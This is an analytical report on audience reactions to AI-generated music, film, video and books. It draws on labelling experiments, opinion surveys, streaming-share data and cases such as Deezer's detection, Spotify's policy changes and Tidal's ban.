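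However, experiments with an average of 1,700 participants can detect very small effects. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of the research, reports that disclosure accounted for 0.9% of the variation in readers' ratings of poems for creativity, and 0.5% for quality and enjoyment. Ratings varied mostly for other reasons, such as readers' tastes and the poems themselves. A publisher can expect an AI label to lower a poem's average rating, but the label barely helps predict whether a particular reader will like it.

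De Rooij's *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments on pictures. According to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, it covers experiments from 2017 to September 2024 that compared art labelled as AI-made with art labelled as human-made or not labelled. The AI label had a small negative effect on sensory judgments, such as those about colour and brightness, and a moderate negative effect on judgments about what a work means, the latter based on 26 studies. Results varied with the viewers' age and the style of the art, and De Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art.

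Still pictures are the nearest well-tested substitute for film and video, but they leave out acting, speech and story. Viewers may care a great deal whether a person crying on screen is real, but hardly care who drew the diagram in an explainer. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing everyone the same scene and varying only what they say about how it was made. Until there are more experiments like that, De Rooij's results are weak evidence about how audiences would respond to an AI label on a feature film.

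### Why a label lowers ratings

Some people dislike AI and may mark down anything they associate with it. One of Stammer and colleagues' participants wrote, "I think it undermines and abuses artists", an objection to the industry that would apply however good the clip was. If this dislike fully explained the label's effect, the label should lower ratings most among people with negative attitudes to AI, but the researchers didn't find that. People with negative attitudes liked the music less in all three groups, including the one that believed it was hearing film soundtracks. Those people may have recognised the sound of AI, or people who are open to new technology may just give higher ratings.

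Groups of about 60 people are too small to rule out such a pattern. Ansani and colleagues' experiment on piano performances, which Stammer's team also reviews, did find that the label's effect depended on attitudes to AI. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's study, though, participants' opinions about AI in music didn't predict which pieces they preferred. Those who strongly opposed it still chose the Suno piece two thirds of the time, often because they thought a person had composed it. Dislike of AI probably explains some of the disclosure effect, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

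People also tend to value work more if they think it took a long time. *Know Your Author* (2026), which tests labels on short fiction, suggests that readers may enjoy a story less if they think a model produced it in seconds. If so, readers should mark down a story that a person wrote with AI's help less than one that AI wrote alone, since somebody still spent time on it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* found lower ratings in both cases. This doesn't settle whether perceived effort matters, because readers may assume that anyone who uses AI puts in little effort. A better test would tell every reader that the author used AI, but tell half of them that she typed one prompt and the other half that she spent a month revising.

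The most directly supported explanation is that an AI label takes away a person to relate to. A poem about the poet's own grief loses something if no poet felt it. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, disclosure reduced enjoyment mainly for first-person poems, although the same difference didn't clearly appear in quality ratings. In the later experiments, readers saw AI writing as "relatively inauthentic and therefore less worthy of their appreciation", according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Wu and Holmes found in an experiment that people engaged less with music labeled as AI even when a human had made it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. They suggest that listeners miss "the human touch that makes art feel meaningful".

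Authenticity may not be separate from the other explanations. A reader who objects to AI, or who thinks the author was lazy, could easily call the work inauthentic too. When readers give low scores for both authenticity and enjoyment, the scores alone are not enough to show that one caused the other.

Finally, participants may guess what the researchers expect and go along with it. In *Detecting Metadata Conditioned Response Drift*, 92 people rated four AI-generated pictures, then rated them again with labels. Ratings rose for the pictures labelled as human-made, but participants could easily guess the purpose of the second round because only the labels had changed. Stammer and colleagues' design has a milder form of the problem because they explained AI music tools to two of the groups, but not to the soundtrack group, before playing any music.

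Some of the results are hard to explain this way. Participants who wanted to please the researchers should have favoured music labelled as human on every question, but Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's labels changed what people preferred without clearly changing what they found effective. The effect on creative writing also persisted when researchers tried several ways to reduce it, whereas participants eager to please might have responded to those attempts too. Even so, participants lose nothing by giving a story a lower score in an experiment. It would be stronger evidence if readers who saw an AI label stopped reading sooner or paid less for the book.

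## What people say they want in surveys

Pollsters ask people directly whether they want songs to carry labels and how they feel about studios using synthetic actors. An experiment that measures how much a label lowers someone's rating of a song can't answer those questions. But pollsters usually don't play or show any examples, so respondents answer based on whatever they imagine "AI music" or an "AI film" to be.

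### The 2026 Deezer/Ipsos survey

In November 2026 Deezer published the second edition of its annual survey on AI and music. For it, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, of whom 6,672 stream music. For the first edition, in October 2025, Ipsos surveyed adults aged 18 to 65 online in the same countries, with quotas to match each country's population.

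The table compares the two editions. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Deezer-Studie*, gives the 2026 figure for skipping, and the rest come from Deezer's own announcements.

| Answer | Who answered | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services should clearly label AI music | Everyone | 80% (fully generated music only) | 80% (AI-assisted music too) |
| I want to know when a service recommends fully generated music | Streaming users | 73% | 72% |
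| Fully generated songs don't belong in the main charts | Everyone | 52% | 60% |
| I would like to filter out fully generated music | Streaming users | 45% | 41% |
| I would skip it without listening | Streaming users | 40% | 43% |
| I would listen at least once, out of curiosity | Streaming users | 66% | 61% |
| AI could reduce creativity in music | Everyone | 64% | 67% |
| AI will bring more low-quality, generic music | Everyone | 51% | 54% |
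| Fully generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods | Everyone | 70% | 69% |

The share of people who use AI at least weekly rose from 36% in 2025 to 49% in 2026. Opinions about AI music changed much less, and not always in the same direction. Streaming users became less curious about it. Slightly fewer of them wanted to filter it out, though Deezer doesn't mark that change as statistically significant.

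About twice as many people want labels on generated songs as want a filter, so many who want labels are apparently willing to have these songs on their streaming service. The shares who would try a generated song and who would skip one add up to 104%, so at least 4% of streaming users gave both answers. They may want to hear one but not a second.

In Germany, Schwarzkopp reports, 33% opposed placing AI-generated songs in any chart and 27% wanted separate AI charts, so 60% would keep the songs out of the main charts. Another 24% would accept them in the main charts with a clear label, and 6% would treat them like any other songs.

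### Differences between countries

Attitudes changed most in the United States, where 37% of Americans called AI a valuable tool for helping musicians create music, down 17 points from 2025. If Ipsos surveyed about as many people there as in Germany, where it surveyed 1,000, chance would rarely move a result by more than four or five points. The drop left Americans close to the eight-country average of 35%.

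The share of Americans who expect AI to play a significant part in music creation also fell, by 11 points to 51%. Deezer counts this as a more negative attitude, but someone who likes AI music could have decided that its importance was exaggerated.

Brazilians were much more favourable, and 61% called AI a valuable tool. They were also the most likely to believe they had heard fully generated music (63%, up from 46%). In Japan, 46% said they had never heard any, compared with 32% overall. Eight countries are too few to show a pattern, but Brazil's results suggest that hearing more generated music doesn't necessarily turn people against it.

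French respondents supported labels most strongly and worried most about creativity, with 76% expecting AI to reduce it. In Germany, half of respondents believed they had heard fully AI-generated music, up from 36%. The share who expected it to become popular fell from 46% to 33%.

### Deezer's interest in the answers

A survey showing that people want labels is useful marketing for Deezer, which advertises itself as the first streaming service to detect and tag generated music and licenses its detector to other companies. *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* (Terroy, 2026) reports that the company publicised the survey together with a filter, due in December, that lets users remove fully generated songs from search results.

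A sponsor can influence survey answers through its choice of questions and their order, even though Ipsos is an established polling company and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the results. In 2025 respondents began with the listening test that 97% of them failed. When they learned the result, 71% were surprised and 52% felt uncomfortable. People who have just discovered that they can't recognise generated music are probably more inclined to ask for labels.

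Support for labels might also be lower if the question mentioned possible drawbacks, such as a higher subscription price or the risk of wrongly labelling a human musician's work.

The 2026 respondents asked for more than Deezer offers. They also want labels on AI-assisted music, which Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Terroy is harder to detect. In France, 88% wanted labels on fully generated music and 90% on AI-assisted music. Many respondents may just be agreeing that labels are good, since it would be strange to care more about a song that AI helped to mix than about one it made from scratch.

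### Whether listeners like AI music less over time

In May 2026 the American public radio broadcaster Michigan Public reported that listeners like AI music "less and less". Its report, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, relies on surveys by Luminate, which sells data to the entertainment industry. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) gives the underlying figures.

Luminate asked Americans aged 13 and over who had heard of generative AI whether they would be more or less interested in music if they knew that AI had produced it. In May 2025, those who would be less interested outnumbered those who would be more interested by 13 percentage points. In a second survey, from late November into December, the gap was 20 points. About 1,700 people answered the question each time, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole change.

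Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that in September 44% of respondents said they would be less interested and 24% said they would be more interested. The gap had already reached 20 points by then and stayed there for the rest of the year, so the figures don't show a continuing decline. The question was about interest in hypothetical music, so the answers also don't show whether people enjoyed actual songs less.

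Few people changed their minds. Schomer notes that the share of indifferent respondents held steady while others moved from positive to negative. Each switch lowers the positive share and raises the negative share by the same amount, so a seven-point change in the gap between them requires only 3.5% of respondents to switch.

Luminate didn't ask people why their views had changed. Schomer told public radio that musicians' campaigns against AI, tiredness of AI and young people's worries about jobs might have contributed. Americans have also become warier of AI generally. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

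Deezer's American results suggest that attitudes continued to worsen after Luminate's last 2025 survey. The two companies asked different questions and both found attitudes worsening, so American attitudes probably did decline. The evidence for a worldwide decline is much weaker, because Deezer's averages across all eight countries changed only slightly.

### Which uses of AI people accept

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,106 American adults whether fifteen uses of AI in filmmaking were acceptable. The table shows the results for eleven of those uses, from YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025). For each use, the remaining respondents weren't sure.

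| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% |
| Visual effects | 61% | 21% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52% | 27% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human script | 33% | 42% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% |
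| Making the whole film without human actors or writers | 18% | 63% |
| Playing a role that a human would normally play | 18% | 65% |
| Replacing all the actors | 11% | 75% |

Most people accept AI for technical jobs and reject it for writing and acting. Luminate found a similar ranking but less enthusiasm when it asked viewers how comfortable they would be with AI in what they watch. In its *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), comfortable viewers outnumbered uncomfortable ones by 10 points for visual effects, while the corresponding margin in YouGov's survey was 40 points. Some people probably think that filmmakers are entitled to use AI effects but would rather not watch them.

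Music listeners also distinguish between uses of AI. In Schomer's figures for late 2025, uncomfortable listeners outnumbered comfortable ones by 13 percentage points for AI-generated instrumentals and 19 points for lyrics. The margin was 22 points for a whole song composed by AI, 25 for an AI voice and 27 for a song in a particular artist's style. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 45% said it was acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI for producing, mixing or mastering, while 54% said a full track with little human involvement was unacceptable.

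People object especially strongly to AI replacing a performer. Germans were slightly more opposed to a favourite act using a voice other than its own (57%) than to a mostly generated song (54%). Hub Entertainment Research's *AI Audiences* (2025) reports discomfort with AI actors even among people most comfortable with AI in general. In advertising, Gallup found that consumers seemed willing to accept AI as a creative tool but less happy for it to replace people's faces and voices.

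### Music, video, film and books compared

In Luminate's September 2025 survey, 44% of Americans said the use of AI in music would make them less interested, and 43% said the same of film and television. Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026) reports that people were most opposed to AI-written news and least opposed to AI in video games. The result for games partly reflects indifference, since 40% said AI would make no difference to their interest.

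Pew Research Center found larger differences between forms. In June 2025 it surveyed 5,023 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, which makes its sample more dependable than one of people who volunteer for online polls. Pew asked them how they would react if they learned that AI had made something they liked. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* reports that 38% said they would like a song less, compared with 49% for a painting and 56% for an informative news article.

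There is less polling on short online video. Emily Thorson, a political scientist, suggests in Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026) that how people feel about AI video depends on why they are watching. Someone watching for entertainment may care only whether a clip is entertaining, while someone trying to learn about a subject may mind more that AI made it. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 35% thought they could always or usually distinguish AI video from video of a real person, compared with 22% who thought they could do the same for music.

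None of these polls included a question about novels. The closest questions were about scripts and news articles, and readers may reject AI-written news because they fear factual errors, which matter less in a romance or a thriller. The experiments on labelled fiction are better evidence about books than any of these surveys.

### How wording changes the answer

YouGov found that 18% of respondents considered "an entirely AI-generated movie without human actors or writers" acceptable. The figure was 33% when filmmakers used AI and "a human-written script to generate all of the visuals and sound". The two films could look much the same on screen, and AI does all the filming and acting in both, but in the second it is a tool for filming someone's script.

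Only one of those films has a human writer, so the 15-point gap isn't purely an effect of wording. The question about replacing all the actors gives a cleaner comparison. A film whose visuals and sound all come from AI has no human actors either, yet only 11% accepted "replacing all actors with AI-generated characters". Everyone answered both questions, so at least 22% of respondents accepted the AI film made from a human script but not replacing the actors. "Replacing" probably made them think of people losing work. Some may also have pictured a cartoon when they read the description of the film.

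Luminate and Pew Research Center also asked about music in different ways. Luminate asked people about music they had never heard; 24% said that AI would make them more interested, and about a third were indifferent. Pew asked how people would feel if they learned that AI had made a song they liked. At most 4% said that they would like it more, but 58% said that their opinion wouldn't change. People seem more willing to accept AI in a song they already enjoy than to seek out an AI song.

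The way researchers group the answers also affects the impression a survey gives. In Schomer's figures, 46% of listeners were uncomfortable with a song composed by AI, 24% were comfortable and 30% were indifferent. Schomer reports both that uncomfortable listeners outnumber comfortable ones by nearly two to one and that most listeners are either comfortable or indifferent.

### Why surveys disagree about young people

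Schomer found that older Americans were the least interested in AI music, while interest fell most among people from 13 to their late twenties. Pew Research Center found almost the opposite age pattern. Among adults under 30, 53% said they would like a song less if they learned AI wrote it, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. The youngest adults were also the most critical in YouGov's survey, where 77% of those under 30 found a fully generated film unacceptable, compared with 63% of those over 65.

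The surveys asked different questions, which explains some of this. A 70-year-old may have no interest in seeking out AI music but see no reason to give up a song she enjoys. Luminate would count her as negative, but Pew Research Center would not.

The choice of age groups also affects survey results. In Luminate's July 2026 results, people aged 13 to 17 were more likely to be attracted than put off by AI in every form Luminate asked about, while those aged 18 to 24 were strongly negative. The two groups were 58 points apart on AI-written films and television, and also on AI-generated social media content. Pew Research Center and YouGov survey only adults, so their youngest groups include the critical young adults but not the more favorable teenagers.

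Americans aged 13 to 17 are about 7% of the population over 12, so a survey of Luminate's usual size, 2,000 people, would include roughly 150 of them. The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, but it could easily be ten points wider or narrower.

### Who is interested in generated work

Teenagers are the group that most clearly favours AI-assisted entertainment, but other people are open to it too. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*, 36% of Millennials had no problem with AI-generated lyrics, compared with 37% of teenagers. In YouGov's film survey, 25% of men accepted a fully generated film, twice the share of women. An AI character would make 12% of people aged 30 to 44 more interested in a live-action film, compared with 6% of all adults, but 44% of that age group would be less interested.

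In YouGov's *Half of Britons have seen AI generated actors in ads* (2026), 45% of British respondents found it acceptable to use AI-generated actors in advertisements for humour, and 38% for entertainment or storytelling. But 78% said they would trust a brand less if it used them.

The most optimistic figure comes from a consultancy, Alvarez & Marsal. *Lights, Camera, AI* (2026) reports that 88% of consumers are interested in "adaptive content enabled by AI", and that 69% want stories in which they have an active role. These answers show interest in entertainment that responds to the viewer, but they don't establish that people want AI to replace writers or actors. Someone could like the idea of choosing how a story continues without caring how the studio makes it.

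Hub's respondents also liked some uses of AI more than others. When asked which ones excited them, 36% chose better recommendations and 34% chose better production quality, while 28% chose none. Only 26% were excited about having more content to choose from.

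## What audiences actually play, watch and reject

Many people tell pollsters they would skip a generated song, or play one only out of curiosity. Several streaming services have published figures on what their users play, and generated songs account for very little of the listening. Evidence about video, film and books comes mostly from individual cases.

### The share of listening

Fully AI-generated tracks received about 0.5% of streams on Deezer in early November 2025 (The Verge, *AI music is flooding streaming services but who wants it*) and between 1% and 3% by April 2026 (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, 2026). *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) gives similar figures for Apple Music. The table compares these shares of streams with the shares of new uploads.

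| Service and date | Share of new uploads | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, November 2025 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| Deezer, April 2026 | 44% | 1% to 3% |
| Apple Music, August 2026 | about a third | less than 0.5% |

In November 2026 the trade publication Digital Music News compared disclosures by Deezer, Apple Music, Spotify and the Chinese company Tencent Music. It found largely similar levels of consumption, according to a summary published alongside Resnikoff's *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026).

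Tencent Music's chief executive, Ross Liang, told investors in March that AI tracks were appearing in music rankings, especially AI versions of existing songs, but that he was "not aware of big changes" in how much people played the originals, Music Business Worldwide's *A new Warner deal, an Ed Sheeran collaboration* reports. In May he accused competitors of using copyright-infringing AI tracks "to quickly fill their music libraries" and attract users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *If you thought the US music industry was concerned about AI* (2026). Tencent Music has an interest in criticising its rivals, but they would have little reason to do this if nobody played the tracks. Someone who plays an unlicensed AI cover probably wants to hear the song, though, whether or not AI made the recording.

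Generated songs' rising share of streams on Deezer doesn't necessarily mean that more people are listening, because Deezer considers most of these streams fraudulent, up to 70% in November and 85% in April. Without the fraudulent streams, generated songs had about 0.15% of all streams in November and between 0.15% and 0.45% in April. Genuine listening could therefore have stayed level or tripled, although The Verge infers that people are seeking out AI music less often.

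Comparing uploads with listening also makes generated music look less popular than it is, because the uploads are new and people spend much of their time playing older songs. If songs from the past two years receive a quarter of all plays and generated songs receive 0.45%, then generated songs account for just under 2% of plays of recent music. That share is fairer to compare with their 44% of uploads, though it is still far smaller.

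### Why most generated songs go unplayed

Deezer's figures reflect its own policy as well as its users' tastes. It keeps AI-generated songs out of its algorithmic recommendations, so users have to find them through searches, links or playlists that other people made, and some may never come across them.

Spotify's older data is more useful because the company wasn't yet excluding AI music from recommendations. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) studied data that the piracy site Anna's Archive had collected on nearly all of Spotify's catalogue up to July 2025, including how often people had played each track. They searched Deezer, which labels generated music, for the 53 million tracks released since January 2024 and found 40.7 million of them. Most of the missing tracks came from countries where Deezer isn't available.

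Of the tracks that Deezer had labelled as AI-generated, 93% had few plays or none, and Spotify's recommender rarely suggested them. A policy against AI music can't explain this result. But an unknown song may get no plays because the recommender doesn't show it, and then stay hidden because it has no plays. Unknown human musicians have the same problem. The 93% figure would be better evidence of whether listeners dislike AI music if it were compared with the same figure for human songs of the same age by artists with no following.

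A small group of bulk uploaders also lowers the average. Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of AI artists had released more tracks than all the other AI artists combined. These artists published across many genres, hoping that something would catch on, and produced hits less than a third as often as other AI artists. How a typical generated track performs is therefore a poor guide to how audiences would receive one that somebody had worked on and promoted.

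The study also depends on Deezer's detector, so plays of any generated song it missed count as plays of human music. That could matter if the people who disguise their songs are also the best at making or promoting them.

### Generated songs in people's playlists

Deezer also examined the playlists that new subscribers imported from other services. Of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in those playlists. In that year's Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

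Ipsos asked one group of people what they thought, and Deezer checked the playlists of another. If both figures held for the same group, at least 31% of its members would have a generated track while believing they had none.

People can have at least one AI-generated song saved and still hardly ever play one. If each saved song had a one in 600 chance of being AI-generated, about 57% of people with 500 saved songs would have at least one, but AI-generated songs would make up only 0.17% of everything those people had saved. For the same 57% to have at least one, the share would have to be about 0.4% if people had 200 songs each, and less than 0.1% if they had 1,000.

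These percentages are close to the estimate of genuine listening on Deezer, but the calculation assumes that generated songs are spread evenly across listeners. If they are concentrated among a few fans who save dozens, the overall share must be higher for 57% of people to have one. People also don't necessarily play the songs they save. They may have added a song years ago and forgotten it, or copied a long playlist without hearing all of it.

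People who switch to Deezer may not be typical either. Some probably chose it because it labels AI music and they were tired of finding generated songs elsewhere, which would raise the 57%, while others may have been avoiding AI music for some time, which would lower it. People who transfer their playlists also probably have larger collections than casual listeners, so they have had more chances to save a generated song. Deezer wrote in the opening summary of its announcement that 57% of "people" have generated music in their playlists, but the data cover only its new subscribers.

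Even with those reservations, many people have evidently saved AI-generated songs without knowing it. Listeners in blind tests often can't recognise such songs, and some services didn't label them. People who say in surveys that they would avoid AI music are therefore stating an intention, which they can act on only when they know what they are hearing.

### Acts that found an audience

A few AI personas, artist profiles that present an invented performer, have done much better than average. Sienna Rose attracted almost 3 million monthly listeners on Spotify, including the singer Selena Gomez, according to *Spotify won’t penalise AI songs as they take over playlists*. Spotify counts anyone who played a song in the previous 28 days, even if it came up in an automatic queue and they never looked for another. Three million is only about one in 260 of Spotify's 777 million monthly users.

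The Velvet Sundown, which presented itself as a rock band, had more than 850,000 monthly listeners by the time its AI origin became public in July 2025. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025) notes that the band's Spotify biography included an invented quotation, attributed to Billboard magazine, praising its music. Many people were willing to play the songs when they had little reason to think about how they were made, but the audience figure doesn't show how many would have stayed if they had known from the start.

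Two openly AI-made projects, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, have also appeared on Billboard charts, Michigan Public reports. Monet is an avatar created by Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a Mississippi poet who uses Suno to turn her words into R&B songs. Because Jones writes the words, Monet's songs count as AI-assisted. Her record deal with Hallwood Media was worth several million dollars, according to Billboard.

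Quinn reports on the technology site DIGIT that the AI-generated song "Celebrate Me", credited to IngaRose, reached number one on iTunes in Britain, the United States, France, Canada and New Zealand. The iTunes chart counts purchases, and buying a song is a stronger sign of interest than letting it play in a queue. But few people still buy downloads, so a small number of determined fans can put a song at the top.

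A service can have several generated hits while most of its generated tracks go unheard, so these successes are consistent with a tiny overall share of listening. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told The Verge that genuine listening was "still very concentrated on a few viral tracks".

The AI-generated song "Through My Soul", credited to the invented singer Enlly Blue, had passed 11 million views on YouTube when the composer Adrian Younge recorded a new version in protest. He made it with his ensemble, the Midnight Hour, and the singer Loren Oden, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026). Younge described the original as "constructed rather than performed", asked his musicians for more energy, and later added the song to his touring set. He evidently thought the composition was worth playing but objected to the lack of a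 performance.

### Generated video, advertising and film

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app that let people generate short videos and scroll through a feed of other people's. More than a million people downloaded it in under five days, even though they needed an invitation. But the app tracker Appfigures estimated that new downloads fell 32% in December and another 45% in January, to 1.2 million. OpenAI closed the app in April 2026. Barmack compares generated music with Sora, whose videos few people turned out to want to watch.

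The fall in downloads fits that explanation, but downloads measure new users, not how long existing users spent watching. Generating video is also expensive, especially when most users don't pay, so OpenAI might have closed the app because of its cost even if its existing users were loyal. Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, in its Meta AI app five days before Sora launched.

People may enjoy generating their own work far more than watching or listening to other people's. Suno's users generate millions of songs a day, but generated songs account for very little listening on streaming services. A generator can be popular even if people only want to make things with it, but a video app that depends on strangers watching each other's clips also needs viewers.

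Generated video can do well when it is mixed with other material. Some slop channels on YouTube have large audiences, and their viewers didn't have to choose an app that contained only generated video. Audiences in China may also differ from those in the United States. Barmack, writing separately about AI-produced short dramas in China, concludes that Chinese audiences will watch AI actors.

Advertisers have reacted to complaints in opposite ways. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-generated Christmas advertisement about the stress of the season, then withdrew it within days after viewers ridiculed it online. Coca-Cola faced similar criticism in 2024 for an AI-generated remake of its "Holidays Are Coming" advertisement, but released another generated version in 2025. System1, which tests advertisements on panels of viewers, had given the 2024 version a very high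 score. People who complain online may differ a lot from television viewers, and a company with good test results has a reason to discount the complaints.

The reaction to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer, came mostly from actors. In September 2025 the producer Eline Van der Velden said at an industry event in Zurich that talent agents were interested in representing Norwood. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, replied that Norwood was a computer-generated character, not an actor, and several film stars criticised the idea. The public had seen little of Norwood apart from a short comedy sketch, so the dispute is better evidence of actors' fears for their work than of what viewers would watch.

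Box-office sales would be better evidence, since people have to choose a film and pay for it. But an AI-generated film might fail because of a weak story or little marketing. Researchers would need to compare it to conventional films with similar budgets, genres and numbers of screens.

### Generated books

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and withdrew the British one, after allegations that AI had produced parts of the text. The author denied using AI and said an acquaintance who edited an earlier, self-published version had used it. The book had readers before Hachette took it on, and some of them had raised suspicions about its prose.

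Hachette's decision to withdraw the novel shows that a large publisher took the allegation seriously, but it is weak evidence of how readers respond. Some readers enjoyed the novel, and publishers can also withdraw a book for legal reasons, such as doubts about who owns the copyright or whether the author kept to the contract.

Sales figures alone would have a similar weakness. A generated book with an attractive cover might sell well and then disappoint its buyers. Amazon could learn more from Kindle Unlimited, its subscription service, which pays authors by the number of pages read. It could compare how far readers get in books of the same genre and price, with and without declared AI text. This would misclassify undeclared AI books, but it would measure what readers do after they open a book.

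### What has changed companies' decisions

A music service loses very little money when subscribers ignore generated songs, because those subscribers still pay. But if hardly anyone plays the songs, the service can also remove them without upsetting many people. Only about a million of Tidal's tagged tracks had any plays in three months, and some of those plays may have come from bots. Even so, Tidal's ban will probably remove songs that some subscribers chose to play.

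Public complaint has worked best against individual items, such as the McDonald's advertisement. In December 2026, The Guardian contacted streaming services about AI-generated tracks that weren't labelled as such, drawing on a leaked report from a major record company. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that YouTube updated the tracks, while Apple Music asked their labels and distributors to review them. On Spotify, the flagged tracks by AI artists presented as human were still unlabelled when the investigation was published.

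Listeners have also built their own tools. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes two websites, Soulless Music and SlopTracker, that identify AI music on Spotify because the company did not. The sites help people avoid AI artists and produce public lists that journalists and campaigners can use.

Spotify's general policy changed over about a year. In August 2025 it told NPR that it "doesn't police the tools artists use" (*AI-generated music is here to stay*, 2025). When subscribers later complained about AI songs in their playlists, it said it wouldn't "penalise" the songs (*Spotify won’t penalise AI songs as they take over playlists*). In August 2026 it announced that it would label AI profiles posing as human artists (Gomez Sarmiento, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, 2026). Barmack adds that it would also keep AI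 artists out of its recommendations.

Subscribers' complaints probably contributed to Spotify's decision to act, but it is hard to say how much because so much else happened that year. Musicians campaigned against AI, Deezer promoted its labels, and Apple Music began asking suppliers to declare AI music. The volume of uploads also kept growing, which would have given Spotify reasons to act even if nobody had complained.

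In an organised boycott, people withhold their money or attention together, usually until a company meets a demand. "Say No To Suno", an open letter that artists' rights groups published in February 2026, resembles one in name. Its main complaint, according to Michigan Public, was that generated songs reduce the royalties available to "legitimate artists". Suno has since signed more licensing deals and put limits on downloads, but it has kept growing. Subscribers who leave Spotify for Deezer because of AI music are boycotting Spotify individually, but nobody can tell why they left from the playlists they transfer.

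Artists have some influence that listeners lack, because streaming services need their music and often their goodwill. 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music* points out that Tidal built its reputation partly by collaborating with musicians. When Tidal first stopped paying royalties for wholly generated tracks, before the ban, it said it wanted the money to go to work "directly produced, written, and performed by people". Concern for musicians is therefore a plausible motive, although a smaller service also benefits from being clearly different from Spotify.

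Record companies have even more influence. In July 2026, the major labels called for charts around the world to exclude AI songs (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). In August, Australia's chart compiler, ARIA, decided to remove AI-generated tracks, while streaming services there kept them (Barnett, 2026, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*). ARIA is the record industry's trade association, so it was responding to a demand from companies it represents. Many listeners may agree with the decision, but their agreement doesn't appear to have caused it.

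### Whether people object to AI or to deception

Companies that host generated music have an interest in the argument that audiences mainly object to deception, because it would let them keep the music and add accurate labels. Spotify told NPR in 2025 that its policies focus on how artists present music to listeners, and that it acts against deception and impersonation. Its later label follows the same principle. Houghton reports that Spotify doesn't label an AI persona unless listeners might mistake it for a human.

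Several of the best-known controversies involved deception. The Velvet Sundown used an invented Billboard quotation. Slime Dot, presented as a young R&B singer from Las Vegas with more than 100,000 monthly listeners, denied being AI in an interview with GQ. 404 Media criticises GQ for publishing the interview credulously. Readers could reasonably be angry about a false interview whatever they thought of the songs. Xania Monet's chart success shows that an audience can accept a singer it knows is AI.

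Other objections would remain even if AI music were perfectly labelled. The singer Kehlani condemned AI in the creative arts after Monet's record deal, although Jones had been open about using Suno. According to Hot Press' *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music*, Kehlani called AI unfair to people who had trained and worked all their lives for success in music. The singer SZA objected to pollution from data centres. She also told i-D magazine that AI was producing "stereotypical struggle music" in Black styles and covers that took streams from the original singers, Michigan Public reports.

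Musicians compete with generated music, so their views aren't a good guide to what ordinary listeners think. But some listeners object to both the deception and the music itself. Lee (2026), in *The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*, calls fully generated music an abomination and describes finding it in an algorithmic playlist as a "deeply violating experience". A label might save him from being surprised, but he would still want the song removed from the playlist.

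Deception probably explains much of the anger at particular acts, but people also object to AI-made work when they haven't been deceived. The McDonald's advertisement and Tilly Norwood drew criticism from people who knew that AI had made them. In experiments, people often rate a work lower when it is accurately labeled as AI-made.

Streaming services could test this directly by showing a label to a randomly chosen half of their users, recommending the song equally often to everyone, and comparing how often each group skipped it or removed it from their playlists. Houghton reports that Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue have releases that carry an AI label on one service and none on another, but comparing their plays across services wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because the services have different users and treat generated songs differently in recommendations. Spotify announced its labels together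 with limits on recommendations, so if an AI act's audience fell afterwards, it would be unclear which change had caused it.

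## Whether more releases lower quality

A large increase in releases can lower the average quality of the works on a service without making the best ones any worse. The average falls whenever the new works are worse on average than the existing ones. The worst work almost always gets worse, because any new release could be worse than everything before it, but that matters little if nobody has to see it. The best work stays at least as good as before as long as people keep making good work, and it improves if any new release is better.

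### The random long tail

Economists made a case for large numbers of releases well before generative AI. Home recording and online distribution made releasing a song much cheaper, and the number of new recordings roughly tripled between 2000 and 2008. Record labels would have turned down most of the extra songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, argue that how much these songs added depends on how well labels can predict what people will like.

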